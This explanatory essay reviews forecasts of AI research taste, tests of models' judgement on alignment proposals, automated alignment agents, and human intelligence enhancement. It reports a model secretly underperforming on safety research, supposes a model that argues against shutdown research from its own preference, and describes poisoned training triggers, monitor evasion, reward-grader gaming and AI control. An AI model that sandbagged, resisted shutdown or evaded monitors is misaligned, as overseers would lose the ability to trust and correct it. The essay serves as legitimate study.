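Other forecasts don't include a separate quantity for taste. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the returns to software research as a whole from how much AI efficiency has improved for a given research input. Its median estimate is 1.2, and it puts the chance that the value is above 1, which would mean acceleration, at about 60%. The nearest equivalent in the taste-only calculation is *m*/β, which is about 0.79 on Lifland's median values. METR's *A simpler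 AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same growth law for software but doesn't include superhuman taste. In its model, people concentrate on whatever tasks AI can't yet do. So a forecaster can expect nearly complete automation of AI research within a decade without assuming much about taste. Assumptions about taste matter more for forecasting how fast progress would be afterwards.

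### Where the estimate of *m* comes from

The forecasters measure AI systems in standard deviations from the median human researcher. They then need two numbers: the *taste slope*, which is how many standard deviations AI systems gain as effective compute grows, and the value of each standard deviation. Multiplying the slope by the logarithm of that value gives *m*, up to a choice of units.

For the second number, they assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment, so each standard deviation multiplies that value by about 1.5. Lifland cites a survey of only 12 people in which this multiplier was roughly constant across the upper half of the human range.

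Citation data give a similar figure. In Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists' careers, the spread of the personal factor *Q* implies that a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has a *Q* about 4.1 times the median. But *Q* also reflects skill at execution, so the spread in taste alone could well be smaller. On the other hand, the forecasters' model averages taste across a company's researchers, which may understate how much the best ones matter if they set the direction for everyone else. The reader who summarised the equations raised this problem, and the forecasters replied that they had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time.

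The taste slope is much harder to estimate. The group looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures and assumed taste would behave similarly. This is the main reason the new model gives lower odds of a very fast acceleration than AI 2027 did.

### Objections to the model

The model's biggest weakness is probably that it estimates the slope from other skills. AI systems have caught up with professional forecasters quickly but still struggle to pick the best of their own experiments, so *m* could change a great deal depending on which skill is used. Lifland tells AXRP that how fast taste improves with general capability is the most important parameter for a fast acceleration, and that essentially nobody has studied it publicly. The forecasters argue that an uncertain estimate is better than leaving taste out. Their simulations allow for a wide range of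 values, so the 38% is a reasonable summary of their uncertainty, though not a measurement.

A second objection is that taste depends more on feedback than on capability. Another reader of the December post argues that researchers get their taste from experience with experiments, and that it loses value as the field moves on to different problems. If so, a fixed number of experiments would limit how much taste could improve, and faster progress would make old experience obsolete sooner. If this halved the improvement in taste that AI systems' capability would otherwise allow, an *m* of 0.63 would fall to 0.315, equal to β, and the acceleration in the table would disappear.

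AI systems can get more from each experiment, because many copies of a model can learn from the same result, whereas a human researcher mostly learns from her own projects and her colleagues'. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, suggests that learning from all the agents a company has deployed might make up for how much data current AI systems need. Training on records of past research has also greatly improved small models' judgement. These replies are fairly convincing for small experiments that finish in hours, but weaker for research directions that take years to judge, because running more copies of a model doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

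Taste may also have a ceiling, since nobody can fully predict how research will turn out. The model's "superintelligent AI researcher" is three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top human researcher, which implies a taste of 3.7³, or about 50 times the median. The survey covers only the human range, which ends at 3.7 times the median, so everything from there to 50 is extrapolation. The reader who summarised the equations had "no idea" whether such a researcher could find ideas 50 times better.

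In *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a takeoff model, a team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the best one. If experiments vary in value as much as luck does in the model of physicists' careers, the best of a hundred is worth just under eight times as much as a random pick. A perfect judge would therefore need an enormous list of experiments to do 50 times better. But a superhuman researcher could also think of better experiments and learn more from each result, and the December model counts both as taste.

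A ceiling on research taste matters only if it is fairly low. If taste can't exceed ten times the median, it can double only about 3.3 times from the median, so the acceleration stops early however large *m* is. The forecasters expect the limits in their model to slow the rise to superintelligence only somewhat.

### What would raise or lower the estimate

It would help to know how much effective compute separates the first AI system with a median researcher's taste from the first with a top researcher's. Going from the median, at 1, to the top, at 3.7, takes about 1.9 doublings of taste. That requires nearly 200 times as much effective compute if *m* is 0.248, about 64 times as much if *m* equals β, at 0.315, and eight times as much if *m* is 0.63. If AI systems crossed this range with much less than a 64-fold increase, that would be good evidence for a taste-only singularity, provided the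 estimates of β and of the human range are about right.

Existing tests don't measure this number. Kanke found that larger models' experiments were more often worthwhile, but that doesn't show how much value each model gets per experiment. In a suitable test, several generations of models and some human researchers would choose experiments from the same lists. The testers would then run all the experiments and compare how much the chosen ones improved an AI system. If scores didn't improve over several generations, *m* would have to be lowered. There are already signs of this in safety research, where almost all the models Anthropic tested on proposals scored close to chance.

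Whoever ran the test would also need to know how companies trained the models. If a company started training its models specifically to choose experiments, their taste could jump suddenly without any gain in general capability. Extrapolating from that jump would overestimate *m*, because a company can start such training only once.

### Revisions during 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected date of full coding automation earlier, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than expected. It made only minor changes to Kokotajlo's assumptions about what happens after that, so the update had little to do with research taste.

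*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, changed the estimates of research taste because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Halstead reports that in the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

The table shows the three forecasters' estimates. The last column scales the December value of *m*, 0.248, in proportion to them, on the assumption that this value corresponds to Lifland's earlier estimates.

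| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | Implied *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 |

Kokotajlo's slope was already 3, so he did not change it. If β is still 0.315 for all three, Lifland's median remains slightly below the threshold for acceleration, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's are above it. Modest disagreements about two poorly measured numbers can therefore determine whether a forecaster's central case accelerates or slows down.

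The P-Zero result is surprising given the December model. On Kokotajlo's settings at the time, AI systems would match the taste of the median researcher at an AI company only in about May 2030. But a single model's score mainly shows how good AI taste is now, and estimating the slope requires scores from several models. P-Zero had also not published its results when the forecasters used them, so outsiders couldn't check how well the results support the higher figures.

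The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train a new model. In the simple equation, better algorithms improve taste immediately, but in practice a company must first train a model with them. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely, which partly offset the effect of the higher taste estimates.

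## Does research judgement carry over to alignment research?

In 2026, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in a preliminary test of choosing AI experiments with verifiable results, but did about as well as guessing when choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Either good judgement in one kind of research doesn't carry over to the other, or the safety test is a poor one. The forecasts leave out the first possibility, because they treat research taste as one quantity that grows with capability.

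### Why alignment research is harder to judge

Someone who tries to make an image classifier more accurate finds out within hours whether the idea worked, but many alignment questions concern systems that don't exist yet. A method for keeping models honest might work on every model available today and fail on a later one that can detect when people are testing it, and nobody can try the method on that later model now.

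Success can also be hard to observe. Suppose a company trains a model not to deceive people, and its tests then find no deception. The training may have worked, or the model may now deceive people in ways the tests miss, and the test results would look the same either way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) adds that detecting deception depends on working out what a model believes and intends, which is also difficult.

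Experts also disagree about which research programmes matter. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works largely on *AI control*, which means monitoring and restricting models so that they can't do much harm even if they try. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that this mostly misses the main danger. He worries more that AI systems will produce plausible but wrong solutions for aligning their successors, and that people will believe them. No experiment has settled the question, so two students could learn opposite research tastes from two respected mentors. People develop trustworthy intuitions where they get quick, clear feedback, and researchers get very little of it about which alignment programmes matter.

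Other parts of the field give quick feedback. In an afternoon, a researcher can test how often *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work, or whether an auditing method finds a flaw that colleagues planted. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks", a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, because anyone can check the result. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is much harder to measure.

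### How TASTE compares models with researchers

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) measures how often models agree with experienced researchers when choosing between two proposals for safety experiments. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each proposal. The team discarded weak questions, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

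The same model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of AI grading cut these to three per question, partly by favouring those that resembled the human proposals, and the model polished each into 200 to 250 words. One of the resulting 135 proposals is to test whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing how the system behaves, such as how long it takes to respond.

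Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them scored each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence. To check each researcher's preferences, the team compared them with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. The table shows how often the researcher and the other pair agreed about proposals for the same question, excluding ties.

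| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only among people who were still strongly confident afterwards, and that figure is based on 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Perhaps the discussions helped people learn which of their opinions deserved confidence.

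The transcripts partly explain why they disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. More reading time wouldn't necessarily resolve either kind of disagreement, but it might have prevented the disagreements in the 17% of cases where someone had misread the proposal.

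To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart after discussion. Too few pairs for the same question qualified, so they included pairs for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and other researchers' scores agree with its labels 77% of the time.

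The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

### What a score near chance means

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models guessed independently, the luckiest would score about 60% on average, so Claude Fable 5's result is weaker than it looks. But luck doesn't fully explain the result, because the model's score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately.

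Baig and colleagues also report that the model was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Guessing would very rarely score that high, even allowing for the many pairs that share a proposal. Since its overall score was 60%, this implies that the model was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The models seem to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. When the team hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. Some of the models' poor performance therefore came from failing to follow the instructions rather than from not knowing what makes good research. But an assistant that favours the more direct answer would still be a poor adviser to someone who had asked the wrong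 question.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, which the models couldn't do, and the researchers' agreement was close to chance before the discussion. But the researchers had only about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, whereas a research group deciding how to spend four months would read the earlier literature and perhaps run a pilot experiment.

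The team's filtering of the proposals probably lowered the models' scores too. Before the test, Claude Opus 4.6 threw out most of the proposals it rated poorly. If other models share its standards, this removed the differences they could most easily have recognised, which is another case of range restriction. Only 14% of the researchers' scores were in the top two grades, so the test also contains few proposals of the kind a good laboratory would have to choose between.

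A more basic problem is that the labels record researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the projects. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. If two equally accurate researchers make independent mistakes and agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. But researchers who read the same papers and attend the same workshops may share their mistakes. If the labels were right in only 60% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 60%, the same as Claude Fable 5.

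Today's models score near chance, but probably not because they are wiser than the researchers. A much better judge would probably agree with experts about the plainly bad proposals and would need a consistent reason to disagree about the others. TASTE can't distinguish a model that has surpassed the experts from one that has picked up a strange preference, and this will matter more if models improve.

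### When agents can test every idea

AI systems have done much better at alignment research that has a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results and reuse one another's code.

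For each fault, the score combined three to five benchmarks. On a benchmark where 1 is perfect, the part of the gap that a method closed was

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. This discouraged narrow tricks, because a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but did nothing on a third scored zero. The team also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and had another AI model check the code for cheating.

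The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

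This isn't much evidence that the agents had better taste. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. If ideas vary in quality along a bell curve, the best of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents' average idea could have been 1.5 standard deviations worse than the researchers', and the agents would still have won. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

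A second experiment is more relevant to choosing directions. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting points. The two groups did about equally well. An experienced researcher's direction may add little when an agent can test an idea in half an hour, because a bad start wastes little time. In a project that takes two years to give a result, a bad start could waste all of that time.

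People had also made the most important choices before the agents began, by deciding which faults to study and which benchmarks to trust. Those choices mattered because when agents tried to improve only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues think automated research may soon be practical, but they limit that conclusion to well-characterised failures.

Research outside alignment shows a similar division. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of their human experts on AI research tasks with less than half the computing power for experiments. Studies in political economy have no such score. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies in that field than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

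### Completing unfinished safety papers

Another way to test judgement about safety research is to show a model a paper's main finding and ask what the researchers should do next. Experimenters tried this in 2026 with seven models and four recent safety papers. They removed all 36 follow-up experiments from the papers and asked each model for up to 64 proposals per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether any proposal matched a removed experiment.

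GPT-5.5 recovered about 21 of the 36 on average. Claude Fable 5 recovered 16, fewer than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recovered 19. The two smallest models recovered about 12 each. So capability seems to help somewhat, but the stronger models don't rank in order of general ability. Four papers are too few to rank them reliably.

Results differed more between papers than between models. The models together found all eight missing experiments for one paper, but no model found more than two of the seven for another. That second paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes can behave well until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The other five missing experiments concerned *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train a model on examples that include an instruction to misbehave, so that it won't misbehave without that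 instruction. No model proposed testing whether this familiar remedy leaves the same kind of hidden trigger. Even after the experimenters revealed one of the five, the models found the most closely related one in only about a quarter of runs.

The missing connection may be a good example of what strategic taste adds, since it turned an odd finding about recipes into a warning about a technique that developers might rely on. But the models had been asked to complete a paper, which encourages modest extensions, and some of their unmatched ideas were sensible. One was to check whether someone given the trained model, but not its training data, could discover the trigger. The test would count that idea as a failure, just as TASTE counts any disagreement with its researchers.

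### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Researchers wouldn't need to trust an AI system's taste if they could easily check its suggestions. A model could propose a hundred directions, and people could pick the best. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, argued in 2022 that judging research is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. For example, many physicists who could never have discovered general relativity can follow the argument for it.

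Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He thinks people get this intuition from problems such as equations, whose solutions happen to be easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can work out whether an arbitrary program will stop. This shows that checking isn't always easier, but it doesn't show whether checking is easier in alignment.

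TASTE provides some evidence on that, and it doesn't favour Christiano's side. When two researchers agree on 53% of pairs, their scores correlate at only about 0.09. If they agree only because both partly recognise true quality, each researcher's scores would correlate with true quality at about 0.3, the square root of 0.09. Averaging the scores of ten such researchers would raise this to about 0.7 if their mistakes were independent. Averaging may be more practical than finding one exceptional judge. These figures are rough, because 53% agreement is barely distinguishable from chance.

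But a short proposal is harder to judge than finished research, because readers of finished research can inspect the code, repeat an experiment and look for other explanations of the result. People who are poor at choosing directions could therefore still be good at noticing afterwards that an AI system's work was wrong. They would waste effort on bad projects but wouldn't be misled by the results. Wentworth's worry about plausible but wrong solutions applies where even the finished work is hard to check.

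Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes between tasks with a numerical score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, such as arguments about how future systems will behave. Conceptual work is the hardest to evaluate. He thinks that automating experimental research first could help people automate the rest safely. Results from the agents of Chen and colleagues support the first part of this plan. However, the proposals in TASTE were also for experiments, and researchers still struggled to agree on which were worth running, which is a separate question from whether the results can be checked.

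The main argument for relying on AI systems anyway is that waiting may be worse. Much of the research that makes AI more capable has clear measures of success, so AI agents can speed it up without good strategic judgement. If people choose every alignment project themselves, safety work could fall behind. An adviser that is right only slightly more often than chance can still be useful if it is cheap and makes different mistakes from the people it advises. It could also save time by finding earlier work that a proposal overlooks. Such oversights caused 9% of the disagreements in TASTE.

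The danger is that people will give an adviser like that more authority than its record justifies because it is so good at other things. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets their errors pass. Training could make this worse, because a model rewarded for proposals that reviewers like will learn what persuades reviewers, even where their judgement of research is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but a model like that would be a risky choice for setting a research agenda.

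frmsaul suggests that, for now, AI agents should work on tasks with a clear score while people build theories of what could go wrong, choose what to measure and interpret surprising results. This fits the test results so far. It would also give people more time for the decisions they most often disagree on, though it wouldn't make them better at those decisions.

### Ability and willingness

All of this assumes that a model gives its best judgement when asked. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on some safety research without saying so. A model could therefore score low on a test of safety research because it can't tell good proposals from bad ones, or because it can but doesn't try. More capability would probably help with the first problem but not the second, and might make the second harder to notice.

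The same problem can occur without any general reluctance. A model with excellent judgement might recommend against research on making models easier to shut down because its training had given it a preference about the outcome. Its arguments could all be reasonable ones that a human sceptic might make. Developers can test for such a preference by giving the model pairs of projects that are equally promising by ordinary standards but differ in how much they would restrict AI systems, then checking whether it tends to favour the more or the less restrictive project. This test requires people who can tell when two alignment projects are equally promising.

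## What to expect from people of enhanced intelligence

Some writers on AI risk doubt that anyone alive can judge alignment research reliably, and they propose creating people who can. Parents would use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to select or edit embryos for genetic variants associated with high intelligence, and some of the children would grow up to work on alignment. Supporters prefer this to handing the problem to AI systems partly because more intelligent people would still have ordinary human motives.

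### Noticing that an idea won't work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment* (2023), he says that even 30 to 50 years of hard work wouldn't be enough, because present institutions are "not able to tell whether or not alignment work is real or bogus". *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that unenhanced researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on something that sounds plausible but doesn't work.

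Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that people aren't intelligent enough to tell reliably whether they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. In most sciences experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a mistake about a superintelligent AI system could kill everyone. They hope that people a step or two more intelligent than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer expect an idea to work when it doesn't.

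An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose one alignment proposal in a thousand would work, and a researcher accepts 90% of the proposals that would work and 5% of those that wouldn't. Only about 2% of the proposals she accepts will work, because there are so many more bad ones. To raise that to 90%, she would have to accept only one bad proposal in 10,000. If she worked ten times faster but judged no more accurately, she would accept ten times as many bad proposals, and still only about 2% of those she accepted would work.

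The researcher could also become stricter without becoming more intelligent. A commenter on the online discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* suggests that if over-optimism is the main problem, changes to organisations and personal beliefs might correct it. If her impressions of good and bad proposals follow bell curves with the same spread, she could raise her standard until she accepted only one bad proposal in 10,000 and still accept 21% of the good ones. About two thirds of the proposals she accepted would then work. But she would have to apply the same standard to her own ideas, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out how attached scientists get to their own theories.

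Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence enhancement, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that problems that allow only one attempt depend especially on theory and foresight. He concludes that extra intelligence should help more with making AI safe than with making it powerful, which people can do by trial and error. He also responds to the objection that the world needs judgement rather than IQ, arguing that judgement is itself a difficult mental task that better brains would improve, with no clear limit. This is probably right, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit would be.

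His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. On a bell curve that is about one person in a trillion, so probably nobody has ever been that intelligent. He lists taste and judgement among the abilities that better brains would improve. He thinks the method that will work is germline engineering, which changes the genes a child is born with.

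The writer known as GeneSmith, who co-founded a gene-editing company, is less sure that high intelligence would be enough. In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith calls enhanced children a backup plan in case nobody can solve alignment, and acknowledges that many people with exceptionally high IQs never make a great discovery.

### How much better their judgement might be

In Sternberg's sorting tests, intelligence and judgement of research had a pooled correlation of 0.18, or about 0.28 after correction for unreliable measurement. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that judgement rises by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence. People with an IQ of 145, which is 3 standard deviations above the mean, would then average 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in judgement.

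The table extends this to Benson-Tilsen's goal. The last column is based on the assumption that people's validities as judges average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody has measured that spread, so the column is only a rough guide.

| Intelligence above average | Judgement above average | Share in the top 1% for judgement | Picks the better of two projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 60% |
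| 3 standard deviations | 0.6 to 0.9 | 4% to 7% | 62% to 63% |
| 7 standard deviations | 1.4 to 2.1 | 17% to 41% | 65% to 67% |

A typical person with an IQ of 145 would make only two or three more correct choices in every hundred than an average person. The advantage over working alignment researchers would be smaller, because they are already more intelligent than average. If their average IQ is 130, someone with an IQ of 145 would exceed them in judgement by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

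These figures assume that intelligence causes the better judgement. The students who sorted papers well may have read more science or come from families that talked about it, and editing an embryo for intelligence would not change the family the child grows up in. The figures also assume that the relationship stays linear. Achievement keeps rising with ability within the top 1%, but there are no data for 7 standard deviations. Finally, the figures assume that skill at sorting famous papers from forgotten ones carries over to choosing alignment projects. This is probably the weakest of the three assumptions, since the students were judging finished work in established sciences.

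### Reasons to expect more

Also correcting the sorting tests for range restriction gives a correlation of up to 0.44. At 0.44, someone 3 standard deviations higher in intelligence would be 1.3 standard deviations higher in judgement, and someone 7 standard deviations higher in intelligence would be 3.1 higher in judgement, well inside the top 1%.

Averages also matter less if alignment depends on a few rare insights. Suppose those insights require judgement 5 standard deviations above average, which about one person in 3.5 million has. If judgement rises by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence, such people would be 12 to 30 times as common among those 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence as in the general population, and roughly 400 to 4,000 times as common among those 7 above. This is the best statistical argument for enhancement, because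 even a weak correlation can greatly change the number of exceptional people. At one in 3.5 million, though, more than 2,000 people alive today should already have such judgement, but nobody knows who they are and few of them can be working on alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want many enhanced researchers, not a single genius. They could check one another's ideas, which helps enormously if their mistakes are independent. In the example of the thousand proposals, three reviewers who each accept 5% of bad proposals would all accept a given bad one about once in 8,000 times. Roughly 85% of the proposals that all three accepted would work. However, three reviewers of ordinary intelligence could do this too. Alchemy is a worrying precedent because alchemists made the same mistakes, so adding more of them didn't help. Enhancement would have to make researchers less likely to be wrong in the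 same way, and it might not do that for a generation that learned alignment from the same few teachers.

### Mentors and the limits of foresight

If research taste comes largely from mentors and results, enhanced people would start with the same disadvantages as everyone else. The first of them would learn from unenhanced mentors, none of whom has seen an alignment method tested on a superintelligent system. They could learn more from each result but would have to wait as long as anyone else to get it.

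There is also a limit to what anyone can foresee. If only a quarter of the variation in projects' value is predictable at the start, no judge can have a validity above 0.5. The highest figure in the table, 67%, corresponds to a validity of 0.51, so on that assumption judgement would have stopped improving before 7 standard deviations. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. His example shows that theory can sometimes replace years of trial and error, but physicists could check his predictions afterwards at no risk, and he could build on a mature mathematical physics, which alignment researchers lack.

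### Brilliant scientists who were wrong

Some of the most able scientists have defended bad ideas outside their own fields for years. Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds. From 1970 he campaigned for large doses of vitamin C to prevent colds, and later to treat cancer. Regular supplements do not prevent colds in most people, although they shorten them slightly. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, found that high oral doses did not help cancer patients. Pauling objected that many patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy. The second trial avoided that problem, but he found other faults with it.

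The physicist Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age, which is about 4.5 billion years. In 1862 he calculated it from the rate at which the Earth loses heat, and got between 20 and 400 million years. Many geologists thought the rocks must have taken longer to form. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the true age could be billions of years. Two years later Kelvin narrowed his estimate to between 20 and 40 million.

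Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder to do about concrete, immediate things. He also thinks that understanding makes remote dangers feel concrete. For example, a needle that has just pricked someone with HIV frightens people who know how viruses spread. Kelvin's case fits this argument poorly, because he understood heat better than almost anyone, and this seems to have made him more confident in the wrong answer. However, another very able physicist found the flaw by reasoning.

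Two famous cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. People remember Nobel laureates' errors and forget everyone else's, and other scientists have changed fields with great success, such as Francis Crick, who moved from physics to biology. Stanovich and West's large experiments are better evidence. They found that more able students showed almost as much myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own ideas, as other students. That is a serious problem for the proposal, since this bias is one of the main faults that Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to cure. They could reply that the cure appears only at levels of intelligence above that of any student in those experiments, but nobody can test this until such people exist.

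### What embryo selection can deliver

Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence, but the gains are small. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos and calculates a *polygenic score* for each by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The American company Nucleus Genomics estimates that the best-scoring of ten embryos would have an IQ about 7.2 points higher than an average one and 14.3 points higher than the lowest-scoring one, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026).

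The estimate follows from the same formula as the gain from choosing among projects. The company's score explains about 19% of the variation in ability within families, which is a correlation of 0.44. If embryos from the same parents would differ in adult IQ with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, the expected gain is

0.44 × 10.6 × 1.54 ≈ 7.2 points

This estimate comes from adult siblings' DNA and test results, since no child selected in this way is old enough to confirm it. Other estimates are lower. *The "Smarter" Babies of Silicon Valley* cites Karavani and colleagues' estimate of about 3 points. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) considers polygenic screening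 not ready for clinical use, even for disease.

Even if the company is right about the 7.2 points, the child would gain only about half a standard deviation of intelligence. At 0.2 to 0.3 per standard deviation, the child's judgement would improve by 0.10 to 0.14. More embryos wouldn't help much. By GeneSmith's calculation, 10 embryos give a gain of about 6 points, 100 give 10.5, and 500 give only 12.

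Editing could in theory do far more, because the effects of edits add up. GeneSmith estimates that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points, or 3.3 standard deviations, which implies a gain of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations in judgement. But as of early 2025, no one had made more than about ten edits in stem cells. Scientists also can't yet reliably turn a heavily edited human cell into a healthy embryo. According to Benson-Tilsen's survey, the main obstacle is restoring the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active during development.

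### The wait for the first researchers

A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, so around 2046 to 2051. An advocate in the discussion of enhancement thought the technology for editing children might be another five to eight years away. That puts the first edited researchers in the 2050s, and if judgement needs years of feedback, they would be at their best a decade or more later.

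GeneSmith puts the chance that AI will have taken over the world before the first enhanced generation grows up at more than 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development and that governments would first have to stop the race to superintelligence. Their plan therefore accounts for the long wait, but it is only as realistic as a halt lasting decades.

Enhancing adults would avoid most of the delay, and an experienced researcher would keep the taste she already had. Benson-Tilsen gives 2 or 3 standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit on the gain from editing adult brain cells, partly because many relevant genes act only in childhood. Delivering the edits safely to enough of the brain is also an unsolved problem.

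A laboratory could get a similar average improvement without enhancement by using a test of research taste to choose researchers. If test scores correlated at 0.7 with real judgement, the top-scoring quarter of candidates would average about 0.9 standard deviations above the applicant pool's mean in judgement, as much as the optimistic estimate for an extra 45 IQ points. Nobody has such a test for alignment research, and building one would require knowing which past choices were good. But developing it would probably take years rather than a generation, and it would also help identify which enhanced people had good judgement, if there are ever any.
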